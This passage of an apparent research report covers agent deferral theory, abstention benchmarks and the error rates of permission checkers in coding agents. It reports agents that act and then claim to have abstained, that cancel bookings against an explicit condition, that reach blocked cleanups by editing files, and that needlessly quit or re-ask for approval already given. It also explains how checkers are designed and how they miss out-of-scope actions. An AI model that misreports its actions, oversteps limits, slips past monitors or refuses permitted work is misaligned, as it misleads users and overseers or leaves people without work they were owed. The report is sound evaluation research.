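Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result for mentors whose behavior follows a simple enough pattern. For example, a mentor might delete files older than some cutoff age and keep the rest. If the agent sees the mentor delete a two-year-old file, it can infer that it should delete all older files, and if the mentor keeps that file, the agent can infer that it should keep all newer ones.

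The agent must know the class of possible mentor policies in advance, though not which policy is the right one. Both regret and the rate of asking can approach zero under either of these conditions:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary who chooses each case can force on the best possible learner.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, and situations don't concentrate too heavily on a few points. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases to which policies in the class can assign every combination of answers.

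Age cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff deletes a newer file and keeps an older one. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing an age between those of the oldest file known to be kept and the newest known to be deleted. Cutoffs therefore meet only the second condition, which stops an adversary from picking exact ages. In the negative result, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

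The algorithm approximates the class with a finite set of policies and gives each one a weight. In each round it picks a policy, usually one with a high weight, and considers the action that policy recommends. It also asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of the policies that disagreed with the answer.

Before acting, the algorithm checks whether the situation is familiar by searching its stored cases for the nearest one in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that case is too far away, it asks the mentor and stores the answer. To delete a file without asking, for example, an agent needs a similar case in which the mentor deleted the file rather than kept it.

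Learning the weights limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity check limits the risk of each one. With T rounds and situations described by n numbers, the number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+1)), while the risk of each shrinks roughly as T^(−2/(2n+1)). Multiplying the two gives a regret of about T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms, which approaches zero as T grows.

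The result compares runs of different planned lengths, and a longer run uses a stricter familiarity check from the start. It doesn't mean that one agent becomes safer the longer it runs. If the mentor is perfectly safe, the agent's accumulated risk can't fall during a run.

### Actions that change what comes next

That work considers only whether the agent avoids catastrophe, but a company also wants the agent to be useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent whose actions affect which situations it faces next. Some changes are irreversible, and there are no resets. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point.

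In their example of why the agent needs help, the agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside information, the agent cannot tell which is which, and it cannot undo the choice after trying one.

The proof works through increasingly difficult problems. It starts with a learner that sees the right answer in every round and converts it into one that learns only when it asks. Adding a familiarity check then produces an agent that avoids catastrophe. The paper also shows that any agent with such a guarantee gets nearly as much reward as the mentor. For example, if a run lasts 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, and the agent's mistakes raise its chance of reaching a state the mentor would have avoided by at most one percentage point, the resulting loss in expected reward is at most about 10.

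The bounds on lost reward and on the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Plaut and colleagues describe this as "only barely sublinear" for large n. The next table shows the number of questions from this formula with all constants set to 1, so the real numbers could be higher or lower.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Questions in a million actions | Actions needed for a 1% rate of asking |
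|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 (3.2%) | 100 million |
| 2 | 100,000 (10%) | 1 trillion |
| 5 | 316,000 (32%) | 10^24 |
| 10 | 534,000 (53%) | 10^44 |

The total number of questions can grow even as the rate of questions falls. When each situation is described by a single number, an agent asks for help on 3.2% of actions in a run of a million and 1% in a run of 100 million, but the total rises from 32,000 questions to a million. A company whose agents take 50,000 actions an hour would reach a million actions in 20 hours. At three minutes per question, answering the 32,000 questions would occupy about 80 mentors for all 20 hours.

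The bound on the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks just as slowly, so when each situation is described by ten numbers, it guarantees almost no protection over a million actions. The theorem shows that an agent can eventually become safe and self-sufficient, but not that it will do so within a real system's lifetime.

### A pessimist with a mentor

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) keeps a set of plausible theories of the world, as do the worst-case filters of Bengio and colleagues. It adds theories from the highest weight down until they cover a chosen share β of its belief, such as 95%, and picks the plan with the best worst-case reward under those theories. It uses no measure of distance between situations.

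To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one theory of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. It calculates what the mentor would earn under that theory, then defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero. Suppose its best plan is worth 0.5 in the worst case and the sampled mentor would earn 0.8. If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent has a 15% chance of deferring.

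Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event for the first time by itself, even if its designers never defined that event. For any event, some false theory matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can rule this theory out, as with the untested type of storage folder. If β is close enough to 1, the false theory stays in the set and the event's worst-case value is zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

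The proof applies equally to harmless events, so the protection also makes the agent less useful. A new and better way of doing a job is unprecedented too, and the agent may have to wait for the mentor to try it first. The agent can still outperform the mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor flips a coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

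These results are consistent with the impossibility theorem because Cohen and Hutter fix one environment and let time run indefinitely, while Plaut and colleagues choose the hardest problem anew for each length of run. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the theories the agent considers. They give no limit on how long the agent takes to become self-sufficient, and the number of questions can be infinite even if the probability of asking approaches zero. If the chance of asking at step t were 1/√t, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in a million steps and 20,000 times in 100 million. Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent has a large but finite limit on expected deferrals. Neither agent is practical to compute exactly in a general environment.

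### A test in a vaccine warehouse

Suppose the company buys a refrigerated warehouse for vaccines and lets its agents control the cooling. Vaccines that get too warm are ruined, so the agents can't learn by trial and error. The mentor is an engineer who has run the site for years.

The theory guarantees only that an agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. If each of the engineer's decisions is 99.99% safe, she has only a 37% chance of making 10,000 of them without ruining any stock, and an agent with zero regret would do no better. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is almost always safe.

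These theories require the mentor to choose the action, whereas many real systems ask a person to approve or reject the agent's proposal. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognize that a sequence of actions is dangerous, even if it is too complicated for the mentor ever to have carried out. The engineer might never design a 40-step defrosting plan that overloads the backup power supply, but she might approve one that looks reasonable. Asking her what she would do is closer to the theory, but takes more of her time.

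The mathematics also assumes that the mentor answers before anything else happens. If a compressor fails at 3 a.m., the vaccines may spoil in an hour while the engineer is asleep. The company could give the agent a fallback that is safe in every such case, such as starting a spare compressor, and let it ask afterwards. The main loss would then be the extra electricity. Without such a fallback, waiting is dangerous, and the company needs someone on call or should not let the agent run the cooling.

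The agent will ask less over time only if new situations eventually resemble old ones. Suppose four readings matter and each has ten distinguishable levels. That makes 10,000 combinations, which the engineer could cover in 100 days at 100 answers a day. With eight readings there are 100 million combinations, which would take more than 2,700 years. The agent needs answers only for combinations that occur, so it may still learn quickly if the warehouse spends most of its time in a few hundred of them. Records of the engineer's past decisions could also spare her many questions. But if the company keeps changing its products and equipment, the agent may remain safe but will keep asking questions and save the engineer little work.

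Even if situations recur, the agent must recognize which ones are new. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. Saeed and colleagues tested a simple detector that measured how far each input's text was from familiar text. This distance alone predicted errors barely better than chance. When they removed the correct option, the text stayed the same, so the detector treated the input as familiar.

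The warehouse could have the same problem after a technician replaces a compressor. The temperature readings may look exactly as they did before, although the new machine needs different handling. The agent finds a match among its stored cases, follows the engineer's old answer and doesn't ask. A stricter distance limit wouldn't help, because the distance is zero. The company would have to add the compressor's model and maintenance history to the agent's observations, but then each situation would contain more numbers and the agent would ask the engineer more questions.

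## Experiments on agents that decide for themselves when to stop

The theories of asking for help specify exactly when an agent should defer. A developer can instead tell a language model to stop when it is unsure and let it judge when that is. Experiments measure how often such an agent stops when it should and how often it abandons work it could have done.

Early tests evaluated single answers. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) and *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) measure how often models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 35,000 questions that have no answer. These results are a poor guide to how agents behave. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares written refusals with tool calls on 2,304 prompts. When models had tools, they made tool calls for unsafe requests they had refused in chat, in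 some cases for 66% of those requests. A company that chose a model by its chat refusals would therefore overestimate the agent's safety.

### Permission to quit

Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 models on the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the agent's tools, such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Most requests are legitimate but leave out something important, and the simulator creates conditions in which a mistake is likely. In one task, the user wants to send all their bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note lists two addresses and the transfer is irreversible.

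Each model attempted the tasks with three different prompts. The baseline didn't mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if no available action was clearly safe, if it needed more information to act safely, or if it couldn't judge the consequences. It also told the agent to keep going if it could safely find out more. A researcher who didn't know the benchmark wrote these rules.

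In the bitcoin task, the baseline agent sent the money to the first address. With the second prompt, the agent noticed the ambiguity and sent the money anyway. With the third, it stopped and asked which address to use.

Another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Merely permitting agents to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. The explicit rules raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The effect of the rules varied widely between models.

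| Model | Tasks quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | +0.67 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | +0.43 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | +0.29 | +0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

The average loss of helpfulness was small partly because some models ignored the rules. Five of the six open-weight models quit fewer than 9% of tasks, and the group's average helpfulness rose slightly. The six proprietary models' helpfulness fell by an average of 0.10, and GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its original helpfulness.

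GPT-5 quit far less often than Claude 4 Sonnet but got nearly the same safety score (2.11 against 2.22) and a much higher helpfulness score (1.91 against 1.03). A more capable agent can often find a safe way to do the job, so a high quit rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgment.

### How quitting can look free

Claude 4 Sonnet quit 104 of the 144 tasks, yet its average helpfulness hardly changed. The scorer must have given credit for quitting, because if every quit had scored zero, the other 40 tasks would have had to average about 3.7 on a scale with a maximum of 3. If those 40 tasks scored as well as the model's baseline average, the quits averaged about 1.03, almost as much as its baseline attempts.

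The scoring instructions base the score on how likely it is that the agent achieved the expected results, but they also give credit for asking for information the agent can't find or explaining why it can't finish. An agent that asks which bitcoin address to use does both. Some credit is reasonable, since a precise question is more useful than a transfer to the wrong address. But the user still has no completed transfer, and the score doesn't measure how much finished work the company lost.

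Quitting also could not reduce helpfulness by much, because the baseline was already low. Claude 4 Sonnet's baseline score was 1.05, and a score of 1 means that the agent had only a small chance of having done the job.

ToolEmu's helpfulness score also depended on safety. Its original helpfulness prompt "essentially asks whether the agent completed the task safely," according to *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), so a reckless transfer could lose points for both safety and helpfulness. Plaut, who supervised the quitting study, removed the safety wording and trained four small open-weight models on ToolEmu tasks to improve safety, helpfulness or both.

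Across these training runs, the safer models were consistently less helpful, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Training for both goals at once produced a model that fell on the same line. Yet the training data included runs that scored well on both, such as runs in which the agent gathered information and then offered the user clear options. These experiments changed the models' training and not just their prompts, so they can't be used to directly correct the quitting results. They suggest that caution appears to reduce helpfulness less when the helpfulness score includes safety.

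A bigger problem is that ToolEmu contains only tasks designed to be risky, so the quitting study can't give a false-block rate for ordinary work. An agent that quits 72% of risky tasks might quit 2% of ordinary ones, or 40%. If 98% of a company's tasks are harmless, that difference largely determines how much useful work the company loses.

### Pairs of nearly identical tasks

Liu and colleagues designed AgentAbstain, a set of 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, to measure both errors. The agent can complete the first task in each pair. The second task changes one thing in the request, the data or the tools, so that the agent should decline or ask a question. For example, a user asks the agent to check that a file is the approved 2024 version of a draft law and then write a briefing on it. In the altered task, the version is listed as 2024 in the file's own record but as 2025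 in the official registry.

An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. If an agent acts at random with probability p, its chance of getting both right is p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%, so a higher score requires telling the two versions apart.

When the task is to take an action, such as sending an email, the agent must both withhold the action and tell the user that it is declining or needs an answer. When the task is to produce a report, only the response counts. A language model judges the responses, and it disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 4 of 200.

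The 17 models averaged 45.7%, and the best scored 59.5%. The table gives results for six models. The last column is an estimate, calculated from other figures in the paper, of how often each model declined or asked when it should have completed the task.

| Model | Original tasks handled correctly | Altered tasks handled correctly | Both correct | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% | about 6% |
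| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% | about 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% | about 9% |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 69.8% | 49.6% | about 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% | about 5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% | about 15% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were effectively tied, but they made very different mistakes. Gemini rarely abandoned tasks it should have completed, but it mishandled about a third of the tasks it should have declined. Opus declined more of those tasks, but it also stopped about one in five of the tasks it should have completed. Opus was the only model that did better on the altered tasks than on the originals. The average model handled 81% of the originals and 59% of the altered tasks correctly.

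An agent can fail an altered task without doing harm. In 18% of runs on these tasks, the agent withheld the action but didn't tell the user anything was wrong. In 20%, it went ahead, and in nearly 3% it acted and then said it had abstained. If silent stops counted as successes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score would rise from about 59% to 75%. That is the fairer way to measure harm prevention. But stopping silently makes the agent less useful, because the user doesn't know what to fix and may not realize the work has stopped.

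### Which problems agents miss

The benchmark includes eight kinds of reason to abstain. Averaging the 17 models' scores for each kind gives these results.

| Reason to abstain | Pairs with both versions correct |
|---|---|
| The agent lacks a necessary tool | 67% |
| A necessary tool keeps failing | 56% |
| The agent discovers a new risk, such as a legal hold | 55% |
| The request omits a necessary detail | 51% |
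| The request has more than one meaning | 39% |
| The action has very serious consequences | 36% |
| The instructions contradict each other | 33% |
| The evidence conflicts | 28% |

An agent can easily detect a missing tool because it has a list of its tools, but to detect conflicting evidence it must compare facts that may each look normal. In one task, location records placed a user at two points about 7 kilometers apart within ten minutes, which is impossible on foot. None of the models tested on this task pointed this out. Some relied on a verification tool that checked only whether the times matched.

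The low score for serious actions is worrying because an agent should need less evidence to stop when the possible loss is larger. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the agents declined or asked in 63% of the altered tasks that would have changed something and 62% of those that required only a report. Many of the changes were irreversible, so the agents apparently gave little weight to whether a mistake would produce a bad report or delete an archive.

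### Seeing the problem and acting anyway

Some reasons to abstain appear only after the agent starts using its tools. In 74% of the cases where agents mishandled these tasks, they had received the warning and carried on. In 23%, they never found the problem, and in 3%, they acted before it could appear. Better information would therefore fix only a minority of these failures.

In one such task, the user asked the agent to cancel a booking only if a verification tool confirmed the traveler's identity, but the tool returned errors. GPT-5 tried it four times and refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 got five errors and cancelled anyway. Opus 4.7 never called the tool, but checked the account another way and cancelled. Some users might accept that check, but the cancellation broke an explicit condition.

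*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) similarly reports that agents searching for information rarely stop using a source after judging it useless. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent will stop just because it has correctly described the problem.

The 115 runs in which agents acted and then said they had abstained are especially dangerous because the user may believe nothing happened. On altered tasks that would have changed something, GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of its runs and GPT-5.2 in about 9%. In the flight example from the start of this report, seven models cancelled the booking before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

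An agent can also look safe by accident. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal checking account that held $4,825.33. The simulated bank rejected the transfers, so no money moved. A test that checked only the final balance would not have distinguished these attempts from deliberate refusals.

### Ability and restraint

Liu and colleagues found that better task performance didn't reliably bring better restraint. Across the task pairs, a model that completed the original task was, if anything, slightly less likely to decline the altered one, with an average correlation of −0.10. On 16 pairs, at least 16 of the 17 models completed the original, but at most one handled the altered version correctly.

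Comparisons within model families are also mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed about as many original tasks as Gemini 3 Flash and did about 21 points better on the altered ones. GPT-5.5 completed more original tasks than GPT-5.4 (87% vs. 77%) but handled fewer altered tasks correctly (61% vs. 68%).

GPT-5.5 had nevertheless become better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Liu and colleagues separate this ability from an agent's general readiness to stop, and GPT-5.5 had also become more inclined to act. A company that looked only at the lower abstention score could miss the improvement.

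Small differences between models may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model for the main results, and the margin of error for a model's overall score is about 5.5 points either way. When they ran GPT-5.5 three times, its result changed on 16% of altered tasks, but its overall score moved by only 2.5 points.

### What a cautious instruction costs

Liu and colleagues also tested cautious instructions on both halves of each pair, which wasn't possible in the quitting study. A mild version allowed the agent to ask or decline if an important detail was unclear. A strong version required it to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to stop if any check failed. They wrote the strong version knowing all the benchmark's categories, so it may work less well elsewhere.

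| Model and prompt | Original tasks correct | Altered tasks correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual prompt | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, strong prompt | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, usual prompt | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, strong prompt | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, usual prompt | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strong prompt | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% |

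The strong prompt helped the two models that had acted too readily. DeepSeek gained 24 points on the altered tasks without losing any completed work. Opus was already cautious, and the same prompt made it abstain needlessly on 41% of the original tasks, up from 19%. Its ability to tell original tasks from altered ones hardly changed, so the prompt mostly moved it along the same risk-coverage curve.

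The agent should abstain on half the tasks in the benchmark, a much larger share than most companies would see. Suppose it should abstain on only 20 of every 1,000 tasks. At the measured rates, Opus with the strong prompt would handle about three more of those 20 correctly but complete 193 fewer of the other 980. Gemini 3 Flash would handle about six more correctly and complete 69 fewer. The real losses could be smaller, because many ordinary tasks are probably easier to recognize as harmless than tasks designed for this benchmark. Still, a prompt that improves the paired score can be a bad choice when reasons to abstain are rare and most mistakes do little harm.

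Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found an even sharper loss in a concurrent study of personnel and server management. They gave seven models 120 scenarios in which the agent should pause and 24 in which the user had supplied everything necessary, including explicit approval. With a cautious prompt, GPT-4o stopped in 83% of the hazardous scenarios, up from 53%. But it completed only 1 of the 24 approved tasks without needless friction, down from 19, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given.

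The quitting study also tested GPT-4o, and a different cautious prompt reduced its helpfulness from 1.16 to 0.85. The loss looks much larger when the test includes tasks the agent clearly should finish. The effect also depends on the model. The number of tasks completed fell from 6 to 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but rose from 11 to 15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The fall from 19 to 1 is too large to dismiss as chance, but small differences between models mean little because the sample of safe work is narrow. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian made the 144 scenarios from 24 originals and five paraphrases of each, so the 24 safe scenarios appear to come from only four situations. With a separate check before each tool call, the models stopped 88% to 91% of hazardous actions and completed 75% to 92% of approved tasks.

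Instructions can also fail on partly finished work. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 200 reports of software bugs that needed no further changes. The agents tended to change the code anyway. Telling them to reproduce the bug first helped somewhat, but they then left partly fixed bugs alone even when more work was needed. A test with only fully fixed bugs would not have revealed this problem.

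### Results on newer models

Another concurrent study, *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026), adapts existing tests of web shopping, command-line work and question answering. As Liu and colleagues describe it, some tasks become impossible because of a false premise, a missing item or another obstacle. The study measures both whether agents stop and how quickly. An agent that eventually gives up may already have wasted hours of computing time or changed files. But *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* argues that the study's fixed search budget acts as a deadline, so some agents may stop because the budget is running out rather than because they recognize that the task is impossible.

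*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a later project from the same group, tests newer models and tries to improve them without retraining. It changes the harness, which is the software around a model that manages its instructions, memory, tools and stopping rules. One model analyzes the agent's failures, and the system uses the analysis to revise the harness and create new tasks that target the remaining weaknesses. The system keeps a revised harness only if, on separate validation tasks, it improves either correct abstention or success on both halves of a pair without lowering the other.

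The final test has 60 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request, but a change to the environment makes one impossible. With a simple harness, GPT-5.6-Luna completed 41 of the possible tasks and declined 37 of the impossible ones. With the revised harness, it completed 46 and declined 50. Its paired score rose from 48% to 70%, matching the stronger GPT-6-Astra with the simple harness, at an estimated 85% lower cost per task.

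The agent made fewer errors in both directions, which suggests that the revised harness made it better at telling the tasks apart. Greater caution alone would probably have reduced the number of completed tasks. The gain of five completed tasks is small enough to be partly luck, but across 19 other models, the same harness raised correct abstention by an average of 15 percentage points and the paired score by 12.5.

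The 70% score isn't directly comparable with the 59.5% on AgentAbstain because the tasks differ. HERA also tests whether an agent recognizes that a request is impossible, which is different from recognizing that it is dangerous. An agent could learn to report a missing file and still delete the wrong archive when it has every tool it needs.

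## Measured error rates of permission checkers in coding agents

Some coding agents use a permission checker in addition to their own judgment about when to stop. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, a second model reviews commands. OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code have similar checkers. Measured error rates vary widely. Anthropic reported that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. An independent test of all three products on operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, found false-block rates of 10% to 37% and miss rates of 54% to 93%.

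### How auto mode decides

A developer might ask Claude Code to tidy up a project, and the agent might read 40 files, edit three of them, run a script and delete old branches from a shared server. According to Anthropic's March 2026 description of auto mode, the system handles these actions in different ways.

1. The file reads run immediately. A fixed list covers tools that can't change anything, and users can add rules for particular commands.
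2. The three edits also run without a check because they are inside the project folder, where the developer can review and undo them with version control.
3. The script and the deletion go to the checker, as do web requests and file operations outside the project. A fast first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking." If it doesn't object, the action runs.
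4. If the first stage objects, a second stage receives the same material, reasons about it and makes the final decision.

A user rule that allows every Python command would let most dangerous scripts skip the checker, so Claude Code suspends such broad rules in auto mode.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, which may contain hostile text. Including both made the checker worse on Anthropic's test of dangerous actions. A checker that saw only the commands missed fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Because the chosen design hides tool output, when an agent cancels a job by its number, the checker can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or invented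 it.

The checker is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user approves it. For example, a request to clean up branches doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of them from the server.

### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

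| | False-block rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage has flagged, so it can't catch anything the first stage missed. It released about 95% of the acceptable actions the first stage had flagged, but only about 11% of the dangerous ones.

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose 1 in 1,000 checked actions is dangerous. Over 10,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile if a missed dangerous action is, on average, less than about 780 times as bad as a false block. If a false block costs ten cents, the average missed action must do less than about $78 of damage. If a false block costs $10, the limit is about $7,800. The case for the second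 stage therefore weakens if Anthropic reduces the cost of a false block.

These estimates are rough because they rest on only 52 cases. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed. In a larger test of 1,000 artificial cases of data leaving the company, miss rates were lower but followed the same pattern, rising from 1.8% to 5.7%.

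In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). If the agent then overwrites the branch's history on the server, the checker may treat the general request as consent to that specific act. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no version that was a net improvement.

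Anthropic considers a 17% miss rate a large improvement for users who would otherwise skip every check. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who carefully review each action, though its later tests suggest that few people do.

### What happens after a block

Anthropic calls its approach to blocked actions deny-and-continue. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block, so a mistaken block usually leads only to a retry.

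OpenAI's checker works similarly. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex runs 9,280 of them in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what they can reach, and sends the other 720 to the checker. The checker denies seven, after which the agent continues by a safer route in four cases and stops to ask the user in three.

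Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. These limits stop an agent from endlessly retrying a dangerous action, but false blocks count toward them too. With the first stage alone, false blocks would reach the limit of 20 after an average of about 235 checked actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages. The second stage therefore makes false blocks much less likely to pause a long session rather than only cause retries.

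False blocks on similar commands tend to repeat, which makes the limit of three blocks in a row easier to reach by mistake. A session with 200 checked actions would have 0.8 false blocks on average. If each retry has a 50% chance of another false block, a quarter of those mistakes lead to three in a row, and about one session in five pauses needlessly. A developer at the keyboard can approve the action and resume within seconds, but if the agent is working overnight, a pause at 10:30 p.m. can waste the whole night.

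The details have changed since March. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, the reason given for a block in most sessions is now just the name of the rule the action matched. This probably helps the agent less in finding an acceptable alternative than a written explanation would. In automated runs with nobody to ask, Claude Code originally ended the process when it reached a limit. It now leaves the blocked action undone and lets the agent continue.

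### Usage figures

When Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, it reported that business customers who had adopted it produced about 25% more pull requests. Those users chose the mode themselves, and people who hand long tasks to an agent may produce more pull requests anyway. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their value. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, the figure would combine the time saved by removing approval prompts with the work lost to false blocks, so users could get more done than with constant prompts even if the checker blocked a good deal of acceptable work.

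Anthropic also cites Gusto, a business-software company, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a denial. It calls this evidence that the checker is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure can't establish either point, because it doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include at least one mistaken denial.

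Vorwerck (2026), in the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production*, attributes the number to an analysis by Gusto's team and interviews engineers at Gusto and two other customers. Anthropic selected these companies, so their praise may not be representative, but some of the engineers also describe when they don't use auto mode. One Gusto engineer switches it off and checks each action by hand when working on production systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when the agent reviews colleagues' code for him. If others behave this way, much of the riskiest work never reaches the checker, and usage data will understate both the harm the checker would miss and the work it would block.

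### Tests on ambiguous operations tasks

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, appeared within two weeks of Anthropic's figures. It introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete stored files or clean up code branches. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves the exact target, its extent or the level of risk uncertain.

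The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 81% of the out-of-scope ones went ahead. This was partly because Anthropic exempts edits inside the project folder from the checker, and 93 of the 253 actions were such edits. When the usual cleanup command was unavailable, agents achieved the same result by editing the files that recorded what existed. Version control makes ordinary code edits easy to undo, but the exemption works less well when a file controls something outside the project. Among the 160 actions that reached the checker, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorized ones.

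In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They counted only actions that reached a checker, and classified an action as out of scope if it affected anything outside the targets in the benchmark's reference answer.

| | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked | Sum of the two rates |
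|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 91% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 103% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 111% |

The sum can be compared with that of random guessing, which is 100% however often the checker blocks. For example, a checker that blocked a random 30% of all actions would have a miss rate of 70% and a false-block rate of 30%. The sums for all three products are close to 100%, as is the result from April, and Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of the checkers could tell the two kinds of action apart. On these tasks, Codex and Claude Code differ mostly in how often they block anything, which makes Codex look permissive and Claude Code look cautious.

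Each checker judged the actions of its own agent, so the table isn't a ranking of the products. Decisions also vary between attempts. When Yang and colleagues sent the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's checker three times, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

### Why the results differ so much

The tests measured different things, and chance alone doesn't explain the gap between their results. Even with only 24 cases, the plausible range for Claude Code's miss rate in November is about 35% to 72%, which doesn't overlap with Anthropic's range of 9% to 30%.

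Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that was not in the user's request or any tool output. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The reference answer permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

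No checker could have confidently inferred that rule from the information it received. It could only have adopted a policy for doubtful cases. If it had followed Anthropic's instruction to treat everything unnamed as unauthorized, it should have blocked both the colleague's files and the user's own, since the request named neither. Misses would have fallen toward zero while false blocks rose toward 100%. Anthropic's 52 cases were different because a person had seen each action and recognized it as excessive, often from the command itself.

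Ordinary work also contains fewer doubtful requests. When the user named the target, the agents proposed something out of scope in 0% to 3% of requests. When the user gave only a range of tickets, without saying "my," the share was 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex. Many of these errors come from the agents guessing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 2,208 operations requests of varying clarity, with approval prompts switched off. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs. Signs that a mistake would be far-reaching barely reduced their willingness to act.

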